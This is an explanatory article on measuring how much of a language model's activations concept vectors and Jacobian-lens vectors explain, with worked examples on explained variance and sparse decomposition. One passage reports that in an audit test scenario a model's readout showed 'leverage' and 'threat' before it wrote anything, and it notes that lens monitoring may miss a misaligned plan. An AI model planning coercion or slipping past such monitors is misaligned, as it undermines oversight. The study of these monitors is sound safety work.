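# How much of a neural network's activations concept directions and lens vectors explain

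## What is being reconstructed, and from which directions?

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes with them. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, try to describe an activation as a sum of directions that each stand for something a person can name, such as a topic, a tone, or a word the model may produce later. They then measure how much of the original activation the sum recovers.

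Much of the current interest in that share comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models. The paper introduced a set of directions, each labeled with one vocabulary word. These directions make up a small part of the model's activations, but they mediate most of the effect the researchers could measure on the model's reports and silent reasoning.

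### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It holds a vector at each token position and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the vector and adds the result back in. At any depth, the vector is the token's initial vector plus the outputs of all the layers so far. This running total is called the residual stream, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and the layers exchange information only through it. Within a layer, attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP block works on each position separately. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands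 in a large one.

After the last layer, the network rescales the vector and multiplies it by a fixed matrix, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The product gives every token a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Directions are easy to interpret at this final point, because the further the vector points along the row for "eight", the more likely the model is to produce "eight" next.

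No such key exists for a vector from the middle layers. Its individual entries don't help either, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole residual stream and every matrix that touches it to match would leave the model's behavior exactly the same. A single entry therefore need not mean anything. Researchers look for meaningful directions instead, working from the assumption that a concept corresponds, at least roughly, to a direction in activation space. Adding a vector along that direction should strengthen the concept's influence on the output, and removing it should weaken that influence. Many researchers also suspect that models represent more of these directions than the space has dimensions by letting them overlap. This is called the superposition hypothesis.

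### Concept vectors

The usual way to find a direction for a concept is to subtract one average from another. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) sets out the recipe. Take a set of prompts $D_+$ in which the concept is present and a set $D_-$ in which it is absent, record the activation $a(p)$ for each prompt, and compute

$$u = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{p \in D_+} a(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{p \in D_-} a(p).$$

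Suppose a toy network has only three numbers in its residual stream. Two prompts about spiders give the activations (9, 5, 0) and (11, 3, 2), so their mean is (10, 4, 1). Two prompts about other things give (9, 1, −2) and (11, 1, −4), with a mean of (10, 1, −3). Subtracting the second mean from the first gives (0, 3, 4), the concept vector for "spider". The first entry is the largest number in every activation, but its average is the same with and without spiders, so it is zero in the concept vector.

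A concept vector depends on the baseline subtracted to obtain it. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) distinguishes comparing opposites, such as positive and negative sentiment, from comparing a concept with a neutral reference. Researchers who lack matched prompts without the concept commonly subtract the mean of the whole data set. A "spider" vector measured against other animals will differ from one measured against words of every kind, and neither is the only correct vector for spiders.

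*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) uses a version of the recipe that needs very little preparation. Lindsey gave Claude models the prompt "Tell me about {word}", recorded the activation at the token just before the reply, and subtracted the mean activation over other words. Adding the resulting vectors back into the model at sufficient strength pushed its answers toward the word, so the vectors capture something the network uses. Gurnee and colleagues adopted this method, with 100 other concepts as the baseline.

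A difference of means summarizes two groups by their centers and doesn't measure how far each group spreads. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which the two groups' activations overlap considerably along the line between their means, even though a trained linear classifier separates them fairly well. A concept vector can therefore be a poor guide to whether a single activation contains the concept.

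### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

Concept vectors require choosing the concepts in advance, while a lens provides a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary.

The simplest lens is the logit lens. It takes the activation $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and computes $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$, where norm is the rescaling step. The result is what the model would output if all the remaining layers added nothing. This often works because each layer only adds to a running total and the vector's coordinates tend to stay similar from one layer to the next, though they do drift. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half the layers of two models, BLOOM and the small OPT 125M, the top word in the readout was often just the input token.

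Their alternative, the tuned lens, uses a matrix and a constant for each layer, trained to make the readout match the model's final output as closely as possible. Gurnee and colleagues found that this training makes the tuned lens read out the answer early, so it tends to miss the intermediate steps.

Their own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, corrects for the drift by measuring what an activation does to later outputs. Imagine adding a tiny amount to one entry of the vector at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$. The change travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector, both at that position and at later ones. For small enough changes the shift is proportional to the nudge, and the Jacobian matrix lists the proportions: its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which final entry $i$ changes with starting entry $j$. Write $x_t$ for the activation $h_\ell$ at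 position $t$, and $y_{t'}$ for the final vector at position $t'$. The J-lens uses an average of these matrices,

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}\left(\frac{\partial y_{t'}}{\partial x_t}\right),$$

taken over starting positions $t$, over the same and later positions $t'$, and over a thousand passages of ordinary text. The average is there for a reason. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes an activation's general tendency to bring a word about with whatever that one prompt happens to be doing with it. Averaging over unrelated prompts keeps mainly the general tendency.

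The readout then has the same form as before, with the new matrix inserted:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, gives back the logit lens.

The lens vectors are the rows of the product $W_U J_\ell$. There is one row per token, and each row is a direction at layer $\ell$. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the inner product of its lens vector with the activation. A two-number example shows what the extra matrix does. Let the row of $W_U$ for "spider" be (1, 0), and let

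$$J_\ell = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In this network, the later layers on average double the second entry and carry it over into the first. The logit lens uses only the first entry, so it gives an activation of (0, 3) a "spider" score of zero, even though the second entry represents the concept. The J-lens vector for "spider" is (1, 0) times $J_\ell$, or (0, 2), which gives the same activation a score of 6.

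*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the machine-learning site Hugging Face, shows a similar case in a real model. It applies both lenses to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26 of 34. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, after which words such as "legs" and "claws" rank higher. Here "spider" is an intermediate concept, which the model has to work out to reach its answer even though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

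A readout can show a sensible word even if the network doesn't use the direction behind it. To test whether it does, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a prompt asking for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. They then swapped the activation's coordinates along the "spider" and "ant" lens vectors, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The J-lens provides directions only for concepts with a single-token name, so "prompt injection" shows up as two separate words. Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model's layers, and Gurnee and colleagues cannot tell whether the lens fails there or those layers hold nothing that a word could describe. They also cannot interpret some readouts in the middle layers.

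### More directions than dimensions

A language model's vocabulary has many more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions. The largest version of GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 1,600 dimensions, so a lens with one vector per token has about 31 vectors for every dimension. Mathematicians call such a set overcomplete.

Measuring how much of an activation an overcomplete set of vectors can explain is uninformative without limits on how the vectors are used. In a model with 1,600-dimensional activations, any 1,600 linearly independent vectors can rebuild every activation exactly if all of them can be used with any weights, positive or negative. J-lens vectors typically span the whole residual stream, according to Gurnee and colleagues, so with no limit on their number they would "explain" 100% of any activation, as would 1,600 random directions.

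An activation can also be written as a sum of directions in more than one way. For example, given the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the vector (2, 1) is twice the first plus the second, and also the first plus the third. If the three directions stood for three words, the same activation would have two different descriptions, both exact.

Researchers get an informative answer by limiting how many directions they use. Gurnee and colleagues allow a sum of only $k$ lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative weights. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. Despite its name, the J-space is not a vector space, because adding two of its members can produce a vector that needs up to 50 lens vectors and so falls outside it. Excluding negative weights also makes a reconstruction easier to read, because each word is either present to some degree or absent. A negative amount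 of "spider" would be much harder to interpret. Lindsey similarly notes that reversed concept vectors have no obvious meaning when the baseline is an average over many other words.

With 25 vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions, a good reconstruction is no longer guaranteed, so achieving one is informative about the activation. But 25 well-chosen random directions will also capture a little of any vector by chance, so the lens should get credit only for what it captures beyond that amount.

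### Two different shares

Two questions are easy to confuse. The first is what share of an *activation* a set of directions explains, whether those directions are lens vectors, concept vectors or any others. The activation contains everything the network holds at that layer and position, including grammar and bookkeeping that no one would think to put into words. The second is what share of a *concept vector* the lens vectors explain. A concept vector is a difference between activations, so it leaves out whatever the prompts had in common.

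The toy network from earlier shows how much the share explained can vary. Suppose its lens vector for "spider" is (0, 0, 1), and we measure shares by squared length. The concept vector (0, 3, 4) has a squared length of 25, of which the lens vector recovers 16, or 64%. One of the activations used to compute that concept vector was (11, 3, 2). Its squared length is 134, of which the same lens vector recovers 4, or 3%. The concept vector, used as the only direction, recovers 9% of that activation.

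In Claude the two answers happen to be similar, so they are easy to confuse. For ordinary activations, Gurnee and colleagues found that lens vectors explain at most 10% more than random directions do. For the vectors of concepts named in a prompt, the median share explained is 6–7%. These are percentages of different things, and neither can be calculated from the other.

People want these numbers because they plan to rely on the readouts. Gurnee and colleagues use the J-lens to audit models for concealed intentions, and in one test scenario words such as "leverage" and "threat" appeared in the readout before the model had written anything. An auditor reading such a list needs to know how much of the activation it leaves out. If the best 25 lens vectors recover a tenth of an activation's squared length, a description in those 25 words covers at most a tenth of that squared length, however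 apt the words are. But as *J-Space* warns, a share of variance does not translate directly into an amount of information, and a small component may carry most of what matters for a given task. The uncovered part may also matter, and Gurnee and colleagues decline to claim that monitoring the J-space is enough to catch a misaligned plan.

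## How is the match between a reconstruction and the original measured?

Researchers usually report the match as explained variance, the share of the original's squared length that the reconstruction accounts for. Write $x$ for the original vector, $\hat{x}$ for the reconstruction and $\|x\|$ for the length of $x$. The remainder, $x-\hat{x}$, is the part that the reconstruction misses. For a single vector,

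$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\|x\|^2}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and a reconstruction of all zeros scores 0%. The score is negative if the reconstruction is farther from the original than all zeros would be.

The formula uses squared lengths so that the explained and unexplained shares add up to 100%. By the Pythagorean theorem, when the remainder is at right angles to the reconstruction, their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the original. In the toy network, where the "spider" lens vector explained 64% of the concept vector (0, 3, 4), the reconstruction was (0, 0, 4) and the remainder (0, 3, 0). Their squared lengths, 16 and 9, add up to the original's 25. Their plain lengths, 4 and 3, add up to 7, but the original's length is 5, so shares based on plain lengths would add up to 140%.

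In statistics, variance is the average squared distance of the data from their mean. A single vector has no spread, so here "variance" is a customary name for squared length. Some papers also use the word this way for whole data sets. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, note that their explained variance is a share of squared length because they don't subtract the mean activation first.

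### Subtracting the mean

For a data set of activations $x_t$ with mean $\mu$, there are two common formulas:

$$\text{EV}_{\text{uncentered}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|x_t-\hat{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t\|^2}, \qquad \text{EV}_{\text{centered}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|x_t-\hat{x}_t\|^2}{\sum_t \|x_t-\mu\|^2}.$$

Cagnetta and Acevedo use the first formula. *Aligned Training* (2026) uses the second to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are small networks trained to reconstruct activations from a few of many learned directions, called features. Both formulas have the total error in the numerator, but the denominator of the centered one measures only how much the activations differ from one another.

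A third version replaces the squared error with the variance of the error, computed for each entry of the vector and then summed. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) define explained variance this way. An error that is the same for every activation has no variance, so it doesn't lower this score.

The toy network shows how far apart the three can be. Its two "spider" prompts gave the activations (9, 5, 0) and (11, 3, 2), and its two other prompts gave (9, 1, −2) and (11, 1, −4). The mean of all four is (10, 2.5, −1). Consider three ways to reconstruct them:

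| Reconstruction | Uncentered | Centered | Variance of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overall mean, every time | 92% | 0% | 0% |
| The mean of the prompt's own group | 98% | 71% | 71% |
| The group mean, with 3 added to the first entry | 90% | −31% | 71% |

The first reconstruction is useless as a description because it is the same for prompts about spiders and prompts about anything else. It still scores 92% on the uncentered measure because all four activations share a large first entry. The second reconstruction separates the two groups, but its uncentered score is only 6 points higher. The third has an obvious flaw that isn't reflected in the last column.

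The first two columns are related by a simple formula. If $m$ is the share of the total squared length that the mean accounts for, then

$$\text{EV}_{\text{uncentered}} = m + (1-m)\,\text{EV}_{\text{centered}}.$$

In the toy network, $m$ is 92%. In a real model it can be smaller but still matter. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, sorted activations from Pythia-70M, a small open model, into 4,096 clusters and reconstructed each activation as the center of its cluster. At layer 4, the explained variance was 80.4% without subtracting the mean and 72.0% after subtracting it. By the formula above, the mean accounted for about 30% of the squared length at that layer.

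Leaving the mean in can also lower a score. An SAE has a constant term that can supply the mean, which raises its score under the uncentered formula. A sum of lens vectors has no constant term, so its score is lower if the mean points in a direction those vectors capture poorly. The toy lens vector recovers 3% of the activation (11, 3, 2), but 88% of (1, 0.5, 3), which is the same activation with the overall mean subtracted.

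A share of a concept vector's squared length is more like a centered score than an uncentered one, because the subtracted baseline takes the place of the mean.

### Direction and length

Explained variance mixes two properties of a reconstruction, whether it points the right way and whether it has the right length. The cosine $c$ measures the first and the norm ratio $r$ measures the second:

$$c = \frac{x\cdot\hat{x}}{\|x\|\,\|\hat{x}\|}, \qquad r = \frac{\|\hat{x}\|}{\|x\|}.$$

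The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Doubling the reconstruction's length leaves $c$ unchanged and doubles $r$.

To see how the two combine, expand the squared length of the remainder:

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 = \|x\|^2 - 2\,x\cdot\hat{x} + \|\hat{x}\|^2 = \|x\|^2\,(1 - 2rc + r^2).$$

Dividing by $\|x\|^2$ and subtracting from 1 gives the uncentered explained variance of a single vector,

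$$\text{EV} = 2rc - r^2 = c^2 - (r-c)^2.$$

The last form shows how the score changes when a reconstruction keeps its direction but changes length. The score is highest when $r = c$, where it equals $c^2$. Any other length lowers the score by $(r-c)^2$. In the toy example, the reconstruction (0, 0, 4) of the concept vector (0, 3, 4) has $r = c = 0.8$ and explains 64%. Stretching it to the original's length, (0, 0, 5), lowers the score to 60%, and halving it to (0, 0, 2) lowers the score to 48%.

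When a reconstruction has the best length for its direction, the norm ratio is the square root of the explained share. Gurnee and colleagues call the point in the J-space nearest to a vector its J-space component. This point has the best length for its direction, because multiplying it by any positive number gives another point in the J-space, which cannot be nearer to the vector. Their search algorithm finds the nearest point only approximately, so the relation is approximate in practice.

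For concepts named in a prompt, the reconstruction explained 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. At 6.5%, the reconstruction is about 25% as long as the concept vector, because the square root of 0.065 is 0.255, and the angle between the two is about 75 degrees. The remainder is 97% as long as the concept vector. The two lengths add up to more than 100% because the reconstruction and the remainder are the short sides of a right triangle whose longest side is the concept vector. A quarter of the length sounds like a much better result than a fifteenth of the variance, but both describe the same reconstruction.

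Stretching this reconstruction to the concept vector's full length would make $r = 1$ and lower the score to $2 \times 0.255 - 1$, or about −50%. The score is negative for any length above 51% of the concept vector's, which means a vector of zeros would be closer to the concept vector. In their experiments on the model's reports, Gurnee and colleagues rescale the J-space component and the remainder to the same size before adding them to the model's activations, so that they can compare the effects of the two directions at equal strength. The rescaled component is no longer a good reconstruction of the concept vector.

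The share of variance that a reconstruction explains can be negative, which may surprise readers who know the statistic $R^2$ from ordinary regression, where negative values can't occur. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, explains that $R^2$ means different things in different settings, and that it can be negative when a model is tested on data it was not fitted to. Similarly, a reconstruction's score can be negative if its length comes from somewhere else, such as a trained network, but not if a researcher fits the length to the vector being reconstructed.

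The square root of the median explained share is the median norm ratio, because taking square roots keeps numbers in the same order. A median share of 6.5%, for example, corresponds to a median norm ratio of about 25%. Means don't convert this way. Suppose one vector's reconstruction is perfect, with a cosine of 1, and another's is at right angles to the original, with a cosine of 0. If both reconstructions have the best length, the mean explained share is 50%, but squaring the mean cosine gives 25%. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* reports the cosine averaged over tokens and an explained variance computed from the whole data set, so neither number can be calculated from the other.

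### Reconstructions that are too short

SAEs learn how strongly to use each direction, and the standard training method makes them systematically underestimate it. Training minimizes the squared error plus a penalty,

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where $f_i \ge 0$ is the weight on feature $i$ and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Its purpose is to keep most weights at zero, so that each reconstruction uses only a few features. But it also makes every nonzero weight costly, and the network can lower the total by using weights that are a little too small. Researchers call this shrinkage.

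Suppose an activation has length 5 and lies exactly along one feature's direction, and the penalty is $\lambda = 2$ times the feature's weight. The correct weight, 5, gives a squared error of 0 and a penalty of 10, for a total of 10. A weight of 4 gives a squared error of 1 and a penalty of 8, for a total of 9, the lowest possible. The trained network will therefore produce a reconstruction that has the right direction but is 20% too short. This is easy to miss from the explained variance, which is 96%, but clear from a norm ratio of 0.8 and a cosine of 1.

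A norm ratio below 1 is not by itself a sign of shrinkage, because an imperfect reconstruction *should* be shorter than the original. The J-space component with a norm ratio of 25% has the best length for its direction. What matters is whether $r$ falls below $c$. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call relative reconstruction bias,

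$$\gamma = \frac{\text{mean of } \|\hat{x}\|^2}{\text{mean of } \hat{x}\cdot x},$$

which for a single vector is just $r/c$. A value of 1 means that no overall rescaling would improve the reconstructions, and a value below 1 means they are too short. The one-feature example has a $\gamma$ of 0.8.

A gated SAE is designed to remove the bias by splitting the SAE's work in two. One part of the network, the gate, selects which features to use, and another part estimates how strongly each one is present. The penalty applies only to the gate, so it still keeps the number of features low but no longer pulls down the estimates of their strength. Training works by small adjustments, and a yes-or-no gate doesn't respond to them, so the penalty applies to the gate's scores before the yes-or-no cutoff. A second reconstruction error trains the gate to produce scores that could rebuild the activation on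 their own.

On a one-layer language model and on Pythia-2.8B, these Gated SAEs had a $\gamma$ close to 1, while the $\gamma$ of standard SAEs was below 1 and fell further as the penalty got stronger. The Gated SAEs also needed about half as many active features to reach comparable reconstruction quality.

Correcting the lengths accounted for only a small part of this improvement. Rajamanoharan and colleagues took a trained standard SAE, froze its directions, and let it relearn only how strongly to use each feature. This eliminated the shrinkage, but the reconstructions were still considerably worse than those of a Gated SAE. The penalty had apparently also led the standard SAE to learn worse directions, which rescaling cannot fix.

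Rajamanoharan and colleagues measure quality in these comparisons by "loss recovered", which depends on the model's predictions instead of on geometry. They run the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activation and record how much its prediction error, or loss, increases. A reconstruction that causes no increase scores 100%, and one that raises the loss as much as replacing the activation with zeros scores 0%. A high percentage can make a reconstruction look better than it is, because replacing a residual stream activation with zeros raises the loss so much. At layer 6 of Gemma-7B, the loss rises from 2.54 to 16.15, so a reconstruction that recovers 95% still leaves it at about 3.2. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that zeros are arguably too poor a baseline and suggest that reporting the raw increase in loss may be more informative.

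### Averages and very large activations

A score for a whole data set also depends on how researchers combine the scores of individual vectors. The formulas with sums on the top and bottom add up all the squared errors before dividing. For the uncentered version, this equals an average of the vectors' scores, weighted by each vector's squared length. Researchers can instead compute a score for each vector and take the mean or median, which gives every vector the same weight.

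The choice matters because a few activations are much longer than the rest. Cagnetta and Acevedo note that the first token of every text, and sometimes one other, has an activation ten to a hundred times longer than those of the remaining tokens. If one activation in a 1,000-token passage is 100 times as long as each of the others, its squared length is 10,000 times theirs, and it accounts for 91% of the total. A method that reconstructs the other 999 activations perfectly and returns zeros for this one gets a pooled score of 9%, a mean score of 99.9% and a median of 100%. A method that reconstructs only the long activation gets 91%, 0.1% and 0%.

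Cagnetta and Acevedo encountered a version of this problem in their study of how long SAE features stay active over a stretch of text. They checked how much of the activations the features covered in five open models, and the SAEs reconstructed the giant activations badly. If they had pooled the errors, fewer than one token in a thousand would have dominated the result. At layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, those tokens accounted for essentially all of the error.

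The explained-variance calculation left out any token whose squared length was more than 20 times the median for its layer. This removed at most 0.4% of the tokens in four of the models and at most 0.9% in the fifth, Pythia-160M. The exact cutoff made no difference, because a wide gap in squared length separated the excluded tokens from the rest. The exclusion changed the explained variance by less than 3 percentage points for every model except Qwen3-8B, so results from the other four could not have predicted how wrong the Qwen3-8B score would be without the exclusion.

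Giant activations can also raise the score. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that giant activations can place up to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most. An SAE that reproduces this direction well will score highly even if it reproduces the rest poorly. In one case, an SAE explained 99.96% of the variance while missing 33% of the variance outside that direction. Subtracting the mean doesn't solve the problem, because the giant activations differ from the others and so still count as variance.

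Delisle and Tan propose removing the first principal component before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction. With the same number of active features, this lowered the error on the rest of the activation by up to 33.9%, even though the original figure of 99.96% seemed to leave almost no room for improvement.

Averaging the scores of individual vectors has its own weakness when the mean is subtracted. The denominator of each fraction is then the vector's squared distance from the mean, which can be tiny. An activation at a squared distance of 1 from the mean, reconstructed with a squared error of 4, scores −300%, and a few such scores can drag down the average. The median is much less sensitive to them, but it doesn't show how widely the scores vary. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* addresses this by reporting the mean, the standard deviation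 and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of its metrics.

Mixing the two kinds of average can produce a false result. When Heimersheim first compared clustering with published SAE scores, clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, which only SAEs with more than 100 active features matched. But the SAE scores came from SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, which at the time averaged over single vectors, while Heimersheim had pooled the errors. After Heimersheim used one definition throughout and subtracted the mean, clustering explained 72–87%, comparable to basic SAEs and worse than the better ones. The two definitions were roughly proportional within a layer, but the ratio differed between layers. Either one can therefore rank SAEs at the same layer, as long as every SAE is scored with the same one.

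### Whitened variance

All the measures so far give more weight to directions in which activations vary more. Whitening removes this difference by transforming the activations so that their entries are uncorrelated and all have the same variance. The transformation is based on the covariance matrix $C$, which records how much each pair of entries varies together, as the tutorial *Covariance and Whitening Self Explanation* describes for the residual stream. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) whitens activations before training SAEs, as older methods for finding sparse descriptions of data have long done.

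The same transformation gives another way to score a reconstruction:

$$\text{EV}_{\text{whitened}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (x_t-\hat{x}_t)^\top C^{-1} (x_t-\hat{x}_t)}{\sum_t (x_t-\mu)^\top C^{-1} (x_t-\mu)}.$$

This is the centered formula with the inverse covariance matrix inserted. It divides the error in each direction by how much the activations vary in that direction.

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated entries with a mean of zero and variances of 100 and 1. A reconstruction that gets the first entry exactly right and always returns zero for the second explains 99% of the plain variance and 50% of the whitened variance. A reconstruction that does the reverse explains 1% of the plain variance but still 50% of the whitened variance. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, each whitened direction contributes 0.1% of the total whitened variance, however much of the plain variance it accounted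 for.

This prevents a single direction from accounting for almost the whole score, as in the case Delisle and Tan describe. But directions that hardly vary now count as much as the rest, and some of them may contain only noise. Which version is more useful depends on whether large variation is a sign of importance in the model being studied, and the giant activations show that it isn't always.

Plain and whitened percentages can't be compared or converted into each other, and a reconstruction can look good by one measure and bad by the other. In the two-entry example, the best reconstruction of the activation (10, 0) using only the direction (1, 1) is (5, 5), which explains 50% of the squared length. After whitening, the activation becomes (1, 0) and the reconstruction becomes (0.5, 5). The error of 5 in the second entry is five times that entry's normal spread, so the score falls to about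 −2,400%. The relation between the norm ratio and the explained share also fails after whitening, because a reconstruction with the best length in the original coordinates rarely has the best length in the whitened ones.

### What a paper has to state

Readers can interpret a statement such as "the lens vectors explain 6.5% of the variance" only if the paper also identifies the vector being explained and any mean or baseline subtracted from it. The paper must give the number of directions in each reconstruction and any limit on their weights, since more directions can always explain at least as much. For a score over many vectors, it must state whether the score pools the errors or averages separate scores, which layers and tokens it covers, and whether any tokens were left out. It must also mention any whitening of the activations and any method other than best fit used to set the reconstruction's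 length. It should report the score that random directions would get under the same rules.

The main figures from Gurnee and colleagues differ on several of these points. The 6–7% for prompted concepts is a median over concepts and middle layers, with 16 lens vectors per concept. For intermediates the model works out silently, they report roughly 10–15%, but with 25 lens vectors and with the mean over all intermediates as the baseline, instead of the mean over other prompted concepts. The figure for ordinary activations counts only the excess over random directions and uses a different number of lens vectors at different layers. The gap between 6–7% and 10–15% could therefore come partly from the extra lens vectors or the change of baseline, so the two percentages alone don't establish that lens vectors capture silent intermediates better than prompted concepts.

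## How is a vector split into lens vectors and a remainder?

To split a vector $x$, researchers look for the $k$ lens vectors, and the nonnegative weights on them, whose sum comes closest to $x$. With lens vectors $v_1,\dots,v_n$, the problem is

$$\min_{S,\,a}\ \Big\|x-\sum_{i\in S} a_i v_i\Big\|^2 \quad\text{with } |S|=k \text{ and every } a_i\ge 0,$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen tokens. The closest sum is the J-space component of $x$, and subtracting it from $x$ leaves the remainder.

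Once the tokens are fixed, standard software can find the weights exactly using nonnegative least squares. Choosing the tokens is harder. The largest GPT-2 has 50,257 of them, which makes about $2\times10^{92}$ possible sets of 25, far too many to try. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method finds the best set in every case without an impractically long search.

### Building the sum one token at a time

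In practice researchers use a greedy search, which adds the token that looks best at each step:

1. Set the remainder equal to $x$.
2. Take the inner product of the remainder with every lens vector, usually scaled to length 1, and select the token with the largest result.
3. Update the weights.
4. Subtract the weighted sum from $x$ to get a new remainder, and return to step 2.

For the largest GPT-2, scoring every token in 25 rounds takes about two billion multiplications, which a modern processor does almost instantly.

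The main versions of this search differ in step 3. Matching pursuit, the simplest, gives the new vector a weight equal to its inner product with the remainder and leaves the earlier weights unchanged. Lens vectors are not all at right angles to each other, so a weight that was right for "spider" alone may be too large once "web" is added.

Orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) recalculates all the weights after selecting each token. This gives the best fit for the selected tokens, but solving a new least-squares problem at every step is slow when there are many activations.

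Gradient pursuit, which Gurnee and colleagues use, replaces the full solution with a single improvement step. Let the matrix $V_S$ hold the selected vectors as its columns, and let $r$ be the remainder. The squared error falls fastest when the weights change in proportion to

$$g = V_S^\top r.$$

These are the inner products of the selected vectors with the remainder, which the search has already computed in step 2. The best step size is

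$$\lambda=\frac{r\cdot V_S g}{\|V_S g\|^2}.$$

The algorithm adds $\lambda g$ to the weights and resets any negative weight to zero.

One such step often doesn't reach the best weights. A final nonnegative least-squares refit keeps the selected tokens and solves for their best weights exactly. Gurnee and colleagues use a similar refit in their oracle lens, a related method in which a trained model proposes whole phrases instead of single tokens. A refit can drop a token by setting its weight to zero, but it can't add a better one.

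Similar searches are also useful for other sets of directions. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses one, matching pursuit, to extract sparse representations. The paper cites evidence of hierarchical and multi-dimensional features. The idea that a network's features are nearly at right angles to one another, which is part of why SAEs are popular, doesn't cover these.

### A worked example

Suppose an activation is $x=(4,3,0)$ and the vocabulary has four tokens, each with a lens vector of length 1:

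| Token | Lens vector | Inner product with $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| "spider" | (2, 2, 1)/3 | 4.67 |
| "spiders" | (6, 2, 3)/7 | 4.29 |
| "web" | (1, 0, 0) | 4 |
| "legs" | (0, 1, 0) | 3 |

Suppose we want to describe $x$ with two tokens. The lens vectors for "spider" and "spiders" have the largest inner products with $x$, and their cosine with each other is 0.90. With the best weights, this pair explains 87.2% of the squared length of $x$. But "spider" alone explains 87.1%, so "spiders" adds almost nothing.

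A greedy search also begins with "spider", at a weight of 4.67. This leaves a remainder of (0.89, −0.11, −1.56), whose inner product is 0.06 with "spiders", −0.11 with "legs" and 0.89 with "web". The search therefore selects "web". The weights now depend on the method:

| Method | Tokens and weights | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Top two by inner product, best weights | "spider" 4.35, "spiders" 0.35 | 87.2% |
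| Matching pursuit | "spider" 4.67, "web" 0.89 | 90.3% |
| Gradient pursuit, two rounds | "spider" 4.67, "web" 0.89 | 90.3% |
| OMP, or a final refit | "spider" 3.60, "web" 1.60 | 92.8% |
| Best possible pair | "web" 4, "legs" 3 | 100% |

Gradient pursuit gives the same result as plain matching pursuit here because the remainder is at right angles to "spider" after the first round, so the gradient doesn't change that weight. In a third round, no unused token would have a positive inner product with the remainder. The round would only lower the weight of "spider" to 4.07, which would raise the share to 91.7%. So a round of gradient pursuit can improve the weights without adding a token.

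The best pair is the two tokens with the *smallest* inner products. All the greedy methods miss it because they pick "spider", the best single match, first and cannot replace it when only two tokens are allowed.

A plain ranking is also redundant in a real model. *thinkies v3* is a data set of about 1.6 million concept vectors from the open model Qwen3.6-27B, each with a 16-token description found by OMP with nonnegative weights. According to its documentation, a ranked readout tends to list near-duplicates such as "cost", "costs" and "Cost". On a test document, a sum of the 64 top-ranked tokens, weighted by their probabilities, had a cosine of 0.202 with the target, and using 1,024 tokens didn't help. OMP reached 0.358. When scaled to the best length, the two approximations account for about 4% and 13% of the target's squared length.

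Some of that gap may come from better weights rather than better tokens, because OMP fitted its weights while the ranked sum used probabilities. The data set's comparison also takes place after the Jacobian has mapped each vector to a late layer, so these figures are not shares of the original vector at layer 42.

### Cones and right angles

Sums of $k$ given lens vectors with nonnegative weights form a cone with its tip at zero. With two vectors, the cone is a flat wedge. The four toy vectors give six wedges, one for each pair, which together make up the toy model's J-space for $k=2$. Gurnee and colleagues likewise describe the real J-space as a union of $k$-dimensional cones. Because there are gaps between the cones, the sum of two points in the J-space can fall outside it.

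When the weights are exact, the remainder is at right angles to the reconstruction. To see why, let $y$ be the point in a cone nearest to $x$. Since $y$ already has the best length for its direction, the squared distance $\|x-ty\|^2$ is smallest at $t=1$, where its derivative has to be zero:

$$-2\,y\cdot(x-y)=0.$$

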